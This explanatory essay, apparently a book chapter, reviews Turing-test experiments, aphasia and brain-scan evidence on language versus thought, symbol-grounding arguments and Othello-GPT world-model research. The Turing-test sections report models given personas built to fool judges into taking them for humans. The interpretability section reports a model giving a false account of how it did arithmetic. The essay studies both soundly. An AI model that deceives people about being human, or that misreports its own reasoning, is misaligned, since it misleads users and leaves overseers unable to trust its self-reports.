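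Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person. This is partly right, since ELIZA's low scores suggest that a witness must at least understand the questions and keep track of the conversation. But the real people were just being themselves, while the model was playing a character that researchers had selected because it fooled judges. The researchers themselves suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 with the same instructions.

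The researchers conclude that the test measures how well a witness matches the judge's idea of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

### A test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

Temtsin and colleagues got almost the opposite result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely than earlier researchers had, so they set no time limit and excluded computer science and philosophy students from the games with a machine. In 37 games, all but one of the judges identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine.

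They also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, as a benchmark. Judges identified the man in 16 of 37 games (43%), so by Turing's comparison GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of passing.

The two teams' experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | introverted young person who uses slang | the same | student who writes formally but makes grammatical errors |
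| Time | up to 5 minutes | 15 minutes | no limit, 14 minutes on average |
| Judges | undergraduates and Prolific users | Prolific users | members of one university |
| Games | 254 | 150 | 37 |
| Judge was right | 27% | 41% | 97% |

Luck can't explain the gap. If the judges in New Zealand had been guessing, the chance of at least 36 correct answers in 37 games would have been about one in 3.6 billion.

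Game length is also an unlikely explanation, although Temtsin and colleagues attribute earlier passes to the five-minute limit. Their judges took about 15 minutes on average, and GPT-5 and LLaMa passed in games of that length. Longer games also didn't make judges significantly more accurate within their experiment.

The model and the prompt are better candidates. GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that passed, and even its successor, GPT-4o, lost to the real person in 79% of games when it had no persona. The Canterbury prompt did include a persona, but it specified formal language with frequent grammatical errors in at most two sentences, which is not how most students chat. It also included an instruction to pause before answering. A language model can't do that by itself, so unless the software added a delay, the replies may have arrived suspiciously fast.

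The judges may also have affected the result. They practised using two chat windows before the game, and they shared a campus with the human witness. Jones and Bergen's undergraduates, who also shared a university, did better than the Prolific users. To separate these explanations, someone would have to test GPT-4-Turbo with the slang persona, or GPT-4.5 with the Canterbury prompt, on the same judges. Both results can be correct, since a strong model with a well-chosen persona may pass where a weaker model with a stilted one fails.

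Temtsin and colleagues wrote that they didn't dare to estimate how long it would be before any chatbot had a chance of passing, and noted that Turing had said in 1952 that it would take at least 100 years. Jones and Bergen released the first version of their results in March 2025, within months of Temtsin and colleagues' paper.

### A pass in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a language model to do worse in Finnish. Models have far less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 with 36 people, each of whom acted as a judge and as another judge's human respondent. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes.

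The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to write a suitable persona prompt. The prompt told the imitator "not to appear intelligent or helpful, but to appear credible as an ordinary person". It also recommended small hesitations, forgotten details and some sarcasm. Bergen thought models needed people to give them this kind of guidance, so the newer model may have been better at working out what would seem human. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was, so that judges couldn't use length as a clue.

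At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The researchers summarise this as an identification ratio, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total. The ratio here is (17 − 16) / 36, or about 0.03. A ratio of 1 would mean that every judge was right, and guessing would produce 0. Because 0.03 is not significantly different from 0, they report that the model passed.

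But 36 games are too few to show that judges can't tell the difference. Each judge contributes a score of 1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.97, so the standard error of the average is 0.97 / √36, or about 0.16. The 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus roughly two standard errors, or about −0.30 to 0.36. If no judge is undecided, this corresponds to judges being right between 35% and 68% of the time, so the result is compatible both with judges who usually spot the model and with judges whom it usually fools.

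To claim equivalence, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Shrinking the interval to 0.1 on either side would take about 360 games, ten times as many as this experiment had. If a machine passes whenever the result isn't significant, a smaller experiment makes passing easier. If judges were really right 60% of the time, an experiment with 36 games would fail to detect it about three times in four. This experiment also didn't include a weak chatbot like ELIZA to show that the judges could spot a machine at all.

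The judges' reasons are more informative than the final score. In 58 of the 178 rounds of questions, they relied on language, such as slang, grammar or typos, and were wrong more often than right. Sixteen judges said they had picked an answer because it sounded like spoken Finnish. They gave this reason in 23 rounds and were right in only two. In one round, a judge asked what advice each respondent would give to their 10-year-old self. One said not to worry so much about what others think, while the other recommended taking up exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first because it was missing a comma and contained a colloquial verb form.

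Judges did somewhat better when they considered what the answers revealed about a person's life, or tested known weaknesses of language models. These comparisons are tentative because, in 39% of the rounds, the two researchers initially disagreed about which strategy the judge had used. Still, colloquial language was a notably poor clue. The judges seem to have assumed that a machine would write formally, but the model's prompt included instructions not to.

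### Talking like a member

Segersven and Henttonen draw on a tradition in which sociologists use the imitation game to study people. Harry Collins, who spent decades among physicists searching for gravitational waves, argued that someone can learn to talk about a practice as its practitioners do without being able to do it. He called this ability interactional expertise. For example, a journalist who has covered surgery for 20 years may be able to discuss an operation sensibly with surgeons but couldn't perform one.

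Collins tested the idea on himself. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same set of technical questions, and nine other researchers in the field tried to tell which answers were the physicist's. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

He and his colleagues also asked colour-blind people to pretend that they could see colours normally. Judges found them hard to catch, but usually noticed when people with normal colour vision pretended to be colour-blind. Collins argues that success depends on how much someone has taken part in a group's conversations. Colour-blind people have spent their whole lives in conversations about colour, he says, while most other people have hardly ever heard colour-blind people discuss what they see.

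However, growing up around a group doesn't always make it easy to imitate. In an earlier study by Segersven and colleagues, Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority. Language was the judges' most reliable clue in these games with human imitators, but it misled them when the imitator was a language model.

The idea of interactional expertise lets us say more precisely what a pass could show. Collins had to learn a lot of physics to answer those questions, so somebody who talks like an expert under expert questioning has real knowledge. But Collins still couldn't have built a detector. Similarly, a model that fooled experienced removal workers would probably have a good deal of knowledge about moving house, but judges would have to give it a move to organise to find out whether it could do the job.

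Segersven and Ilkka Arminen tried a game of this kind with rock climbers in 2025. The language model got the facts and the slang right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing. This may reflect a lack of climbing experience, or a weakness of that model and its prompt. Collins's theory suggests that enough exposure to climbers' conversations could make up for never having climbed, so a later model might do better.

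Other researchers have narrowed the game from imitating a group to imitating one individual. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gave a language model ten years of one author's private messages and had it imitate that author in front of friends and colleagues. In 7 of 10 rounds, judges picked the model over a friend who was also pretending to be the author. They picked the real author over the model in 13 of 20. Both results could easily be chance. The rules also limited the conversation to a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and banned obvious questions like what the judge had given the author for a birthday.

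### Did the text give the machines away?

Judges may fail to tell a machine from a person because the text contains no clues or because they miss the clues it contains. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, set out to separate these possibilities. People, GPT-4 and GPT-5 answered questions about short stories that involve things like irony or deception. Judges then saw a human answer next to a model's answer and had to say which was which. More than 3,800 people judged the answers, as did the two models.

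The researchers first tested whether the clues existed. They trained a simple statistical model to classify each answer as human or machine from features such as its length, punctuation and typos. The model separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy, and from GPT-5's with about 93%.

People did much worse. The study measures performance by d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as judges get better at telling two things apart. When asked to find the human answer, people scored 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. The GPT-5 score means they were right perhaps 55–58% of the time. GPT-4's answers were noticeably long, and people used this as a clue. That difference had mostly disappeared with GPT-5, and people made little use of the remaining differences in punctuation and typos.

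GPT-5 scored about 2.0 as a judge because it relied on the right features. But the reasons it gave only partly matched the features that predicted its choices, while people described their own reasons more accurately. GPT-4 had been a poor judge. When it had to find the human answer, it tended to pick the longer one, which was usually the machine's.

These judges read single written answers and couldn't ask follow-up questions, so the results might not apply to conversation. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original judges were right in 55% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial program that detects machine-written text, in 89%.

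The persona prompt reduced Claude's accuracy from 96% to 59% and the human judges' from 69% to 40%. GPTZero was hardly affected, because it looks for statistical patterns in word choice rather than the character portrayed. But it caught ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude caught ELIZA every time. The newer models may also have benefited from training on text by the older witnesses.

The models that passed were therefore indistinguishable from people only to the judges in those experiments. But GPTZero's success at detecting them isn't evidence that they lack intelligence, since a machine could plan a house move perfectly and still be identifiable by its punctuation.

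### A bet on two-hour interviews

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a bet on a much more demanding test. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins. The loser's money goes to a charity the winner chooses.

Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours per candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total. The computer has to meet two conditions:

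1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as those of two of the three people.

The ranking makes this harder than just avoiding detection. Even if the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would fail the second condition about 44% of the time.

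At the pace of the 15-minute games, a judge could send each candidate almost 90 messages in a two-hour interview, compared with about four in the five-minute games. A judge could teach the candidate the rules of an invented card game, play a few rounds and come back an hour later to ask why it had made a particular move. But the rules don't require such questions. A committee that includes both men or their representatives picks the judges, and if those judges spent the two hours on small talk, the test would still provide little evidence about general competence.

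Jones and Bergen's results don't settle Kurzweil and Kapor's bet. The longest games lasted 15 minutes, and Jones and Bergen used neither the bet's panel of judges nor its ranking. The rules allow earlier trials, but the final one is due in 2029.

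## Does the brain's separation of language and thought limit language models?

Judges in a Turing test use what a witness types to infer what it knows and how well it reasons. This usually works with people, because someone who talks sensibly about moving house can normally plan a move too. But brain damage can take away most of a person's language and leave much of their reasoning intact. Some critics of language models conclude from this that learning language can't teach a machine to think, which would make the competence claim false.

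Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) conclude in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that language isn't necessary for any form of thought researchers have tested so far. Much of their evidence for this separation in people comes from patients who have lost language and from scans of the brain's language network, a group of connected areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that become active when people understand or produce spoken, written or signed sentences.

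### Arithmetic without grammar

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men with severe aphasia, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had lost most of their grammar. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills. When the men heard "The man killed the lion" and saw two pictures, they could only guess whether the man or the lion had died.

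Arithmetic also depends on order and structure. Swapping the numbers in 59 − 13 changes the answer, just as swapping the nouns changes who dies. Brackets resemble a clause inside a sentence: 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but anyone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. The men did far better at these problems than at sentences:

| Task | Maximum | Score from guessing | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
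|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken sentences to pictures | 100 | 50 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtracting in either order | 40 | – | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Dividing in either order | 40 | – | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Solving bracket problems | 64 | – | 45 | 52 | 43 |
| Matching single spoken words to pictures | 66 | 16.5 | 60 | 61 | 60 |

Together they made 52 mistakes on the bracket problems, but only seven came from working left to right. They also probably weren't silently turning the sums into words. S.A., for example, could match a spoken number between 20 and 100 to its digits only 46% of the time, yet he got 19 out of 20 multiplications right.

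### Logic and other people's beliefs

S.A. was 57 in that study. When he was 78, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested him and another patient, G.S., on logic in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*. In one task, the patients saw a list such as [5, 7] turn into [7, 5, 7] and had to work out the rule, which might be to copy the last number to the front. In another, they had to complete a grid of geometric patterns. S.A. solved 25 of 30 grids and G.S. solved 26, although neither did better than chance at understanding sentences.

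Kean and colleagues also gave logic problems to healthy adults, with 17 to 23 people per task, while scanning their brains with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen to show which parts of the brain are working harder. They first located each person's language network by comparing its responses to real sentences and made-up words. They then compared easy and hard deductions. One easy deduction starts with the rule that if the block is large, it isn't yellow. The block is large, so it isn't yellow. A harder one uses the same rule, but the block is yellow, so it isn't large.

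People have to read both the easier and the harder version, so any extra activity during the harder one should come from the deduction. The language network showed little or no extra activity. Working out the rules for number lists engaged the multiple demand network, a set of areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task, while deduction engaged still other areas.

Similar evidence exists for reasoning about other people. Suppose someone has secretly replaced the chocolates in a box with pencils. To predict that a visitor will expect chocolates, you have to keep the visitor's false belief apart from what you know. *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning* (2006) reports on PH, a patient with severely impaired grammar who was almost perfect on tasks like this. PH also did well on a wordless test of reasoning about what one person thinks another believes.

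Brain scans match the findings from patients on most of the tasks that researchers have tried. Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011), in *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain*, found little or no response in language areas to arithmetic, working memory, cognitive control or music. Earlier scans had suggested an overlap, but this study located the language areas in each person separately, which makes them harder to confuse with neighbouring areas. One of the regions examined, in the left middle frontal gyrus, was an exception, as *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* acknowledges.

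Judging pictures of events is another exception. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* found that this task engages the language network, but S.A. and P.R. could do it even though their language networks were largely destroyed. The network can therefore be active when people think without words, even if they don't need it.

### Fluent speech with impaired reasoning

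Language can also remain largely intact when thinking is impaired. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson point to people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that causes intellectual disability but leaves language close to typical. They also mention Down syndrome, a weaker example because many people with it have marked difficulty with grammar. Some people with brain damage reason poorly but still seem to have full command of their language.

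These cases weaken the evidence claim, at least if the evidence is only fluency. If fluent speech doesn't guarantee sound reasoning in people, a judge shouldn't infer sound reasoning from a machine's fluency either. Asking for a plan and checking it gives the judge better evidence, because it tests the reasoning directly.

### How complete is the separation?

Researchers disagree about what the patients had lost. S.A., S.O. and P.R. each matched about nine in ten spoken words to the right picture, so they still knew what many words meant. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* argues that such patients may also keep some inner speech. According to the paper, a better test is to study people who can neither produce meaningful language nor match simple words to pictures. In the work it describes, those people reasoned badly.

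*Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* also found a connection between language and reasoning about other people's beliefs. It tested 14 people with a degenerative disease that affects speech and grammar. They were less accurate than healthy people at judging false beliefs in wordless videos, and how well they could repeat sentences best predicted their scores.

Fedorenko and her co-authors have a reasonable answer to this. The language network lies close to areas that do other kinds of thinking, so a large injury or a spreading disease will often damage both. A patient who loses both language and reasoning therefore can't show that one depends on the other, but even one patient who loses language and can still reason shows that reasoning can survive the loss. Scans of healthy people also help, because their brains are undamaged.

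But few patients kept their reasoning, and one of them, S.A., appears repeatedly in the studies. There is strong evidence that adults can calculate and reason without grammar, but weaker evidence that they could do so without knowing any words.

This evidence also doesn't show that people could have *learned* to reason as well without language. S.A. had spoken English for decades before his illness, and Kean and colleagues say their results don't address how children learn logic. Some deaf children spend years with almost no language because they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that these children can still learn mathematics and work out causes, but some of their reasoning develops late, and the lack of language harms many aspects of their thinking. Language is one of the main ways children learn about the world, and the competence claim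 is about what a system can learn from language.

### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, use the brain's separation of language and thought to describe what language models can and can't do. They distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is command of the rules and patterns of a language. For example, English speakers say "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", with a plural verb to match "dogs", even though the singular "bedroom" is closer to the verb. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also draws on reasoning, knowledge and social understanding. To tell someone "You're 15, you can't go to a bar", a speaker has to know the age limit and compare it with 15.

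They warn against two mistakes. One is assuming that anything good at language must also be good at thought, as some of ELIZA's users did. The other is assuming that a system that reasons badly must be a poor model of language. A program that schedules a removal van before the keys are available may still have perfect grammar, and linguists may learn something from how it acquired that grammar.

In 2024 they judged that models were close to human level in formal competence in English but uneven in four functional areas: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. The first judgement still holds in 2026. Their view of formal reasoning is the most outdated, since leading models now solve olympiad problems. But performance is still uneven, as the agents' failures on the banking tasks showed.

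Mahowald and colleagues also observed that more training text greatly improved grammar but improved functional competence less consistently, so developers had turned to further training and outside tools. Developers still build assistants this way, which counts against the strongest form of the competence claim, that predicting text is enough for everything.

As a remedy, they proposed giving models separate parts for language and for other kinds of thinking, as the brain has. Developers could build these parts in, for example by connecting a model to a calculator, or the parts might develop within a single network during training. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looked for separation that had developed during training. The researchers examined five models on ten tasks and found the "circuit" for each task, a small part of the network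 that could do the task by itself.

Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with one another. A circuit for one formal task still performed better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, so the formal circuits may have something in common, but there was no single language module like the brain's. Models have evidently improved at functional tasks without such a module, so a clean separation can't have been necessary for that progress, though it might make models more reliable.

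### The argument against language models

In November 2025 Benjamin Riley, who founded a venture called Cognitive Resonance, made a much stronger argument in The Verge. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* and beSpacific's *Large language mistake*, he reasons roughly as follows:

1. Chatbots such as ChatGPT find correlations between tokens and predict what comes next, so they are models of language.
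2. According to neuroscience, "human thinking is largely independent of human language".
3. Therefore, we have little reason to think that better models of language will match or surpass human intelligence.

Some linguists reject the second step. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, Watumull argues that language creates thoughts instead of just expressing them. Even if the second step is true, the conclusion also requires the premise that a network trained on language contains only what the human language network contains.

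The argument seems to work without this premise because "language" means different things in the first two steps. In the first, it means the text that a model learns from, and in the second, the brain's machinery for words and grammar. That machinery doesn't write text by itself. When S.O. wrote about mathematics as a professor, other parts of his brain worked out the mathematics and his language network put the ideas into sentences, so his text recorded the work of both.

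A model learning from such text has to predict all of it, including the answers to sums. There are far too many sums to memorise, so a model that learns to calculate will predict better. The brain can leave arithmetic to areas outside its language network, but a language model has a single network for everything its training rewards.

Mahowald and colleagues, who include Fedorenko, accept much of this. They write that people can convey a great deal of reasoning and knowledge through language, so a model can learn them from language even if they aren't linguistic. The blogger rollofthedice2, in *The Larger Language Mistake*, also disputes that neuroscience rules out thinking in language models. Still, this only shows that a model trained on text would benefit from learning more than grammar, and experiments are needed to find out whether models do.

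### Comparing models with brains

Researchers can compare a language model with the language network by giving both the same text. They record a person's brain activity while the person reads or listens, and the numbers inside the model as it processes the text. They then test how well a simple formula can predict the brain activity from the model's numbers. The better the prediction, the higher the model's "brain alignment".

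In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues measured how this alignment changed as models learned. They tested models of eight sizes at 34 checkpoints, copies saved at different points in pretraining, up to 300 billion tokens. Alignment with the language network closely followed the growth of formal competence. Functional competence kept developing throughout training but was less closely related to alignment.

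*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. In most people, language depends more on the left side of the brain than on the right. Between about 5 billion and 13 billion tokens of training, a model's internal representations came to predict brain activity on the left better than on the right. The model began to write well-formed prose over the same period, but its scores on school mathematics, world knowledge and common sense showed no matching change.

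The similarity also seems to matter for language itself. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models that researchers altered to remove their brain alignment while trying to preserve their ability to predict text. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models that kept the alignment.

AlKhamissi's results are evidence against Riley's missing premise. If a text-trained model contained only what the brain's language network contains, its knowledge and reasoning shouldn't develop so independently of its resemblance to that network. These results are also relevant to the competence claim in a way that results from finished assistants aren't, because the models had only been trained to predict text. But the models were small by current standards, and their better scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning may partly reflect shortcuts, as with the Winograd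 schemas. The comparison also provides little information about what the extra abilities consist of, which researchers can only learn by examining the model itself.

### What happens inside a model

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers. They identified "features", patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three, along with other features for the language of the reply. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in each language.

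This shows that the model had learned something more abstract than which words tend to follow others, but not that it had gone beyond what the human language network does, because that network also handles meaning. Bilingual people also don't need a separate idea of smallness for each language.

The study's addition example is more informative because arithmetic hardly engages the human language network. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other computed its last digit, 5. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the textbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

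The model had therefore learned a method of calculation that was missing from its explanation. It had probably learned the explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic, and the method from having to predict the answers. People who judge a model's reasoning by its own account can be misled, because that account can be false even when the answer is correct.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had already been trained as an assistant, and that training may have contributed to these abilities. The researchers said that their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But one clear case of arithmetic refutes the premise that a language model can contain only what the brain's language network contains, though it doesn't show that the model is generally intelligent.

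### What is left of the argument

Riley could drop the missing premise and argue that models learn to reproduce reasoning that people have already written down, but can't go beyond it. According to Slashdot, he also says that people create knowledge when they become dissatisfied with their current metaphors. That may be a real difference between people and language models, but the aphasia studies and brain scans described here don't support it, because they tested arithmetic, logic and social reasoning rather than discovery. The claim about dissatisfaction is also partly about motivation, so it belongs with the dispute over goals.

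Kean is more cautious. In PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*, she says that the separation in the brain may help explain both the successes and the "characteristic failures" of reasoning in language models. A network with no clear boundary between wording and reasoning may be easier to mislead by a change of wording. This would fit GPT-4o's inconsistency in completing a customer's request in one conversation and failing it in the next, but other explanations would fit too, and nobody has shown that a missing boundary is the cause.

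Other researchers take language models as evidence that language can do more for thought than Fedorenko allows. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) discusses pragmatic inference, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Many researchers had thought children needed this ability before they could learn a language. A language model lacks it before training and acquires it while learning to produce human-like text.

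A model need not acquire an ability the way a child does. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that language models show only that strong reasoning *can* arise through language alone. People probably learn to divide the world into objects, agents and causes without much help from words, so the success of language models doesn't prove that human thought depends on language. Likewise, the brain's separation of language and logic doesn't prove that a machine must learn them separately.

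How much a machine can learn from text depends partly on what people write down. Text contains many worked sums, but much less about how a wardrobe's weight shifts when two people tilt it on a staircase. Mahowald and colleagues treat the amount of information in language as an open question, and studying S.A.'s brain can't answer it.

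## What can a system learn about the world from text?

People leave many facts about moving house out of what they write. Some critics think even unlimited text wouldn't be enough, because text contains only words. A system could learn exactly which words go with which others and still not know what any of them refer to.

### A dictionary in an unknown language

In 1990 Stevan Harnad gave the example of a Chinese dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese looks up a character and finds other characters, then looks those up and finds more. She could go on forever without learning that one of them means "horse".

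Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, and called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is the connection between words and the things, perceptions or actions they are about. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains that Harnad thought a system made only of symbols would be like a book, whose symbols have meaning for its readers but not for the book itself. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) contrasts this with Searle's Chinese room argument, which was aimed at neural networks as well as symbolic programs. Harnad's argument was aimed only at symbolic systems, and he thought the problem could be solved.

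His solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises, starts with the senses:

1. The system perceives things and can tell how similar they are.
2. It learns which features separate one category from another, such as horses from cows.
3. It attaches names to some of these categories, which grounds a basic set of words such as "horse" and "stripes".
4. It learns other words by combining the basic ones. If someone tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognise a zebra it has never seen.

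Harnad's later *Language Writ Large* (2024) distinguishes direct grounding through the senses from indirect grounding through words. Most words could be grounded indirectly. In 2016 Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues calculated that about 1% of the words in a dictionary could define all the rest. But in Harnad's view, a system with no direct grounding would have no grounded words with which to define others.

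### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a similar argument about language models, by which they mean any system trained only to predict text. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it, which usually concerns something outside language. Their thought experiment goes like this:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable.
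2. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to fit the conversation.
4. A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but B used to say "Cool idea, great job!" after messages with similar wording, so it sends that. A is satisfied.
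5. A bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't connect any of these words to things, so it can't help.

A found the earlier replies meaningful because she supplied the meaning herself, much as ELIZA's users did. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, an early language model, which generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

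The best-known slogan for this view comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. The paper is mostly about the costs and biases of large models, but it also describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that strings together pieces of language according to their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning".

The bear attack is the least convincing part of the story. The octopus has overheard only two people, while a modern language model has learned from trillions of tokens, including a lot about bears, sticks and people who survived attacks. Someone who has never seen a bear can give sensible advice after reading about them. But Bender and Koller claim that, in principle, more text doesn't help if none of it contains information about what the words refer to.

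They also imagine a model that learns from all the valid Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees what any program does when it runs. They argue that it couldn't learn what the programs mean. But the text of real code often records what a program does, because it includes tests, such as a line requiring a function to return 5 when given 2 and 3.

William Merrill and colleagues studied this possibility mathematically in 2021. They found that in some simple languages, statements of this kind are enough to work out which expressions have the same meaning. The task can become impossible when an expression's value can change with its context. English has many words whose meaning depends on context, such as "it", "here" and "tomorrow", so the result for simple languages doesn't prove that text is enough for English.

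### What text could contain

What people write depends partly on what the world is like, so patterns in their writing can reflect patterns in the world. For example, somebody who had never seen a map of England could map its cities fairly accurately from a complete list of the distances between them. But the map might be a mirror image, since the distances alone don't show whether Bristol is east or west of London.

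In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. "Landlord", for instance, is hard to explain without tenants, rent and leases, and "justice" doesn't refer to an object a learner could look at. If they are right, a system could learn much of what words mean from text. They added that researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to tell whether it has such concepts, because its training alone doesn't show this.

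The mirror-image map shows why Harnad would still object. Text can state that Bristol is west of London, but "west" is another word that needs a meaning. Experiments can't settle whether relations between words count as meaning if nothing connects the words to the world. But they can test whether a model trained only on sequences of symbols contains the structure of the situation the symbols describe, or just a long list of which symbols tend to follow which.

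### Othello-GPT

To test this properly, researchers need a world whose state they know exactly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues used the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows where players put their discs but not which discs changed colour.

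The experiment had four steps:

1. **Train on move lists.** The researchers trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.
2. **Read the board from the activations.** Activations are the numbers that a network computes while processing its input. The researchers trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out from them whether each square was black, white or empty. At best it was wrong about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% when applied to an untrained network.
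3. **Alter the board.** A probe might find information that the network never uses. The researchers therefore changed the activations until the probe reported a different board, for example with a black disc on one square instead of a white one.
4. **Check the predicted moves.** They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The original predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors, and the edit reduced this to 0.12. It worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

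Memorising games can't explain these results. When the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the network still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the Othello network represents discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. With those labels, a much simpler probe read up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white. But late in the game, the network often identified the legal moves before it had computed the whole board, so it probably also uses shortcuts. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven other language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

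Othello-GPT has at least a limited world model, meaning an internal representation from which it can predict how a situation would change. This is strong evidence that predicting sequences can teach a network more than which symbols tend to follow which.

However, Othello is an unusually easy case. The moves determine the board completely, every training game is legal, and there are only 64 squares. A written account of someone moving house, by contrast, leaves out most of the house and may contain mistakes. Bender and Koller could also accept the result and point out that nothing connects the network's representation of the board to real discs on a table.

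### Colours and directions

There is some evidence of the same kind for ordinary words. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues examined BERT, a language model trained only on text. According to Li and colleagues, the arrangement of colour terms in BERT's activations resembled a standard three-dimensional colour space, in which similar colours are close together.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) asked whether a model could connect words like these to a world it had never encountered. They used a grid drawn with text characters to show models what "left" meant, then tested them on related words such as "right". Smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 could apply what it had learned to several words it hadn't been taught. This resembles Harnad's indirect grounding, in which a few connections are enough because the learner already knows how the words relate. It also suggests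 an answer to the problem of the mirror-image map, since one example can show which way the map goes.

People can learn about colours from conversation too, as Collins's colour-blind players did. Trott points out in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that if human understanding depends crucially on having a body, models trained only on text can't understand language the way people do. But people who have been blind from birth often know that orange is more like red than like blue, so sight can't be necessary for that knowledge, although blind people can still ground their language in their other senses.

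### Good directions from a poor map

A network can also predict well without learning an accurate model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from shortest routes and another from random wandering. Both gave valid directions for at least 96% of new trips, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

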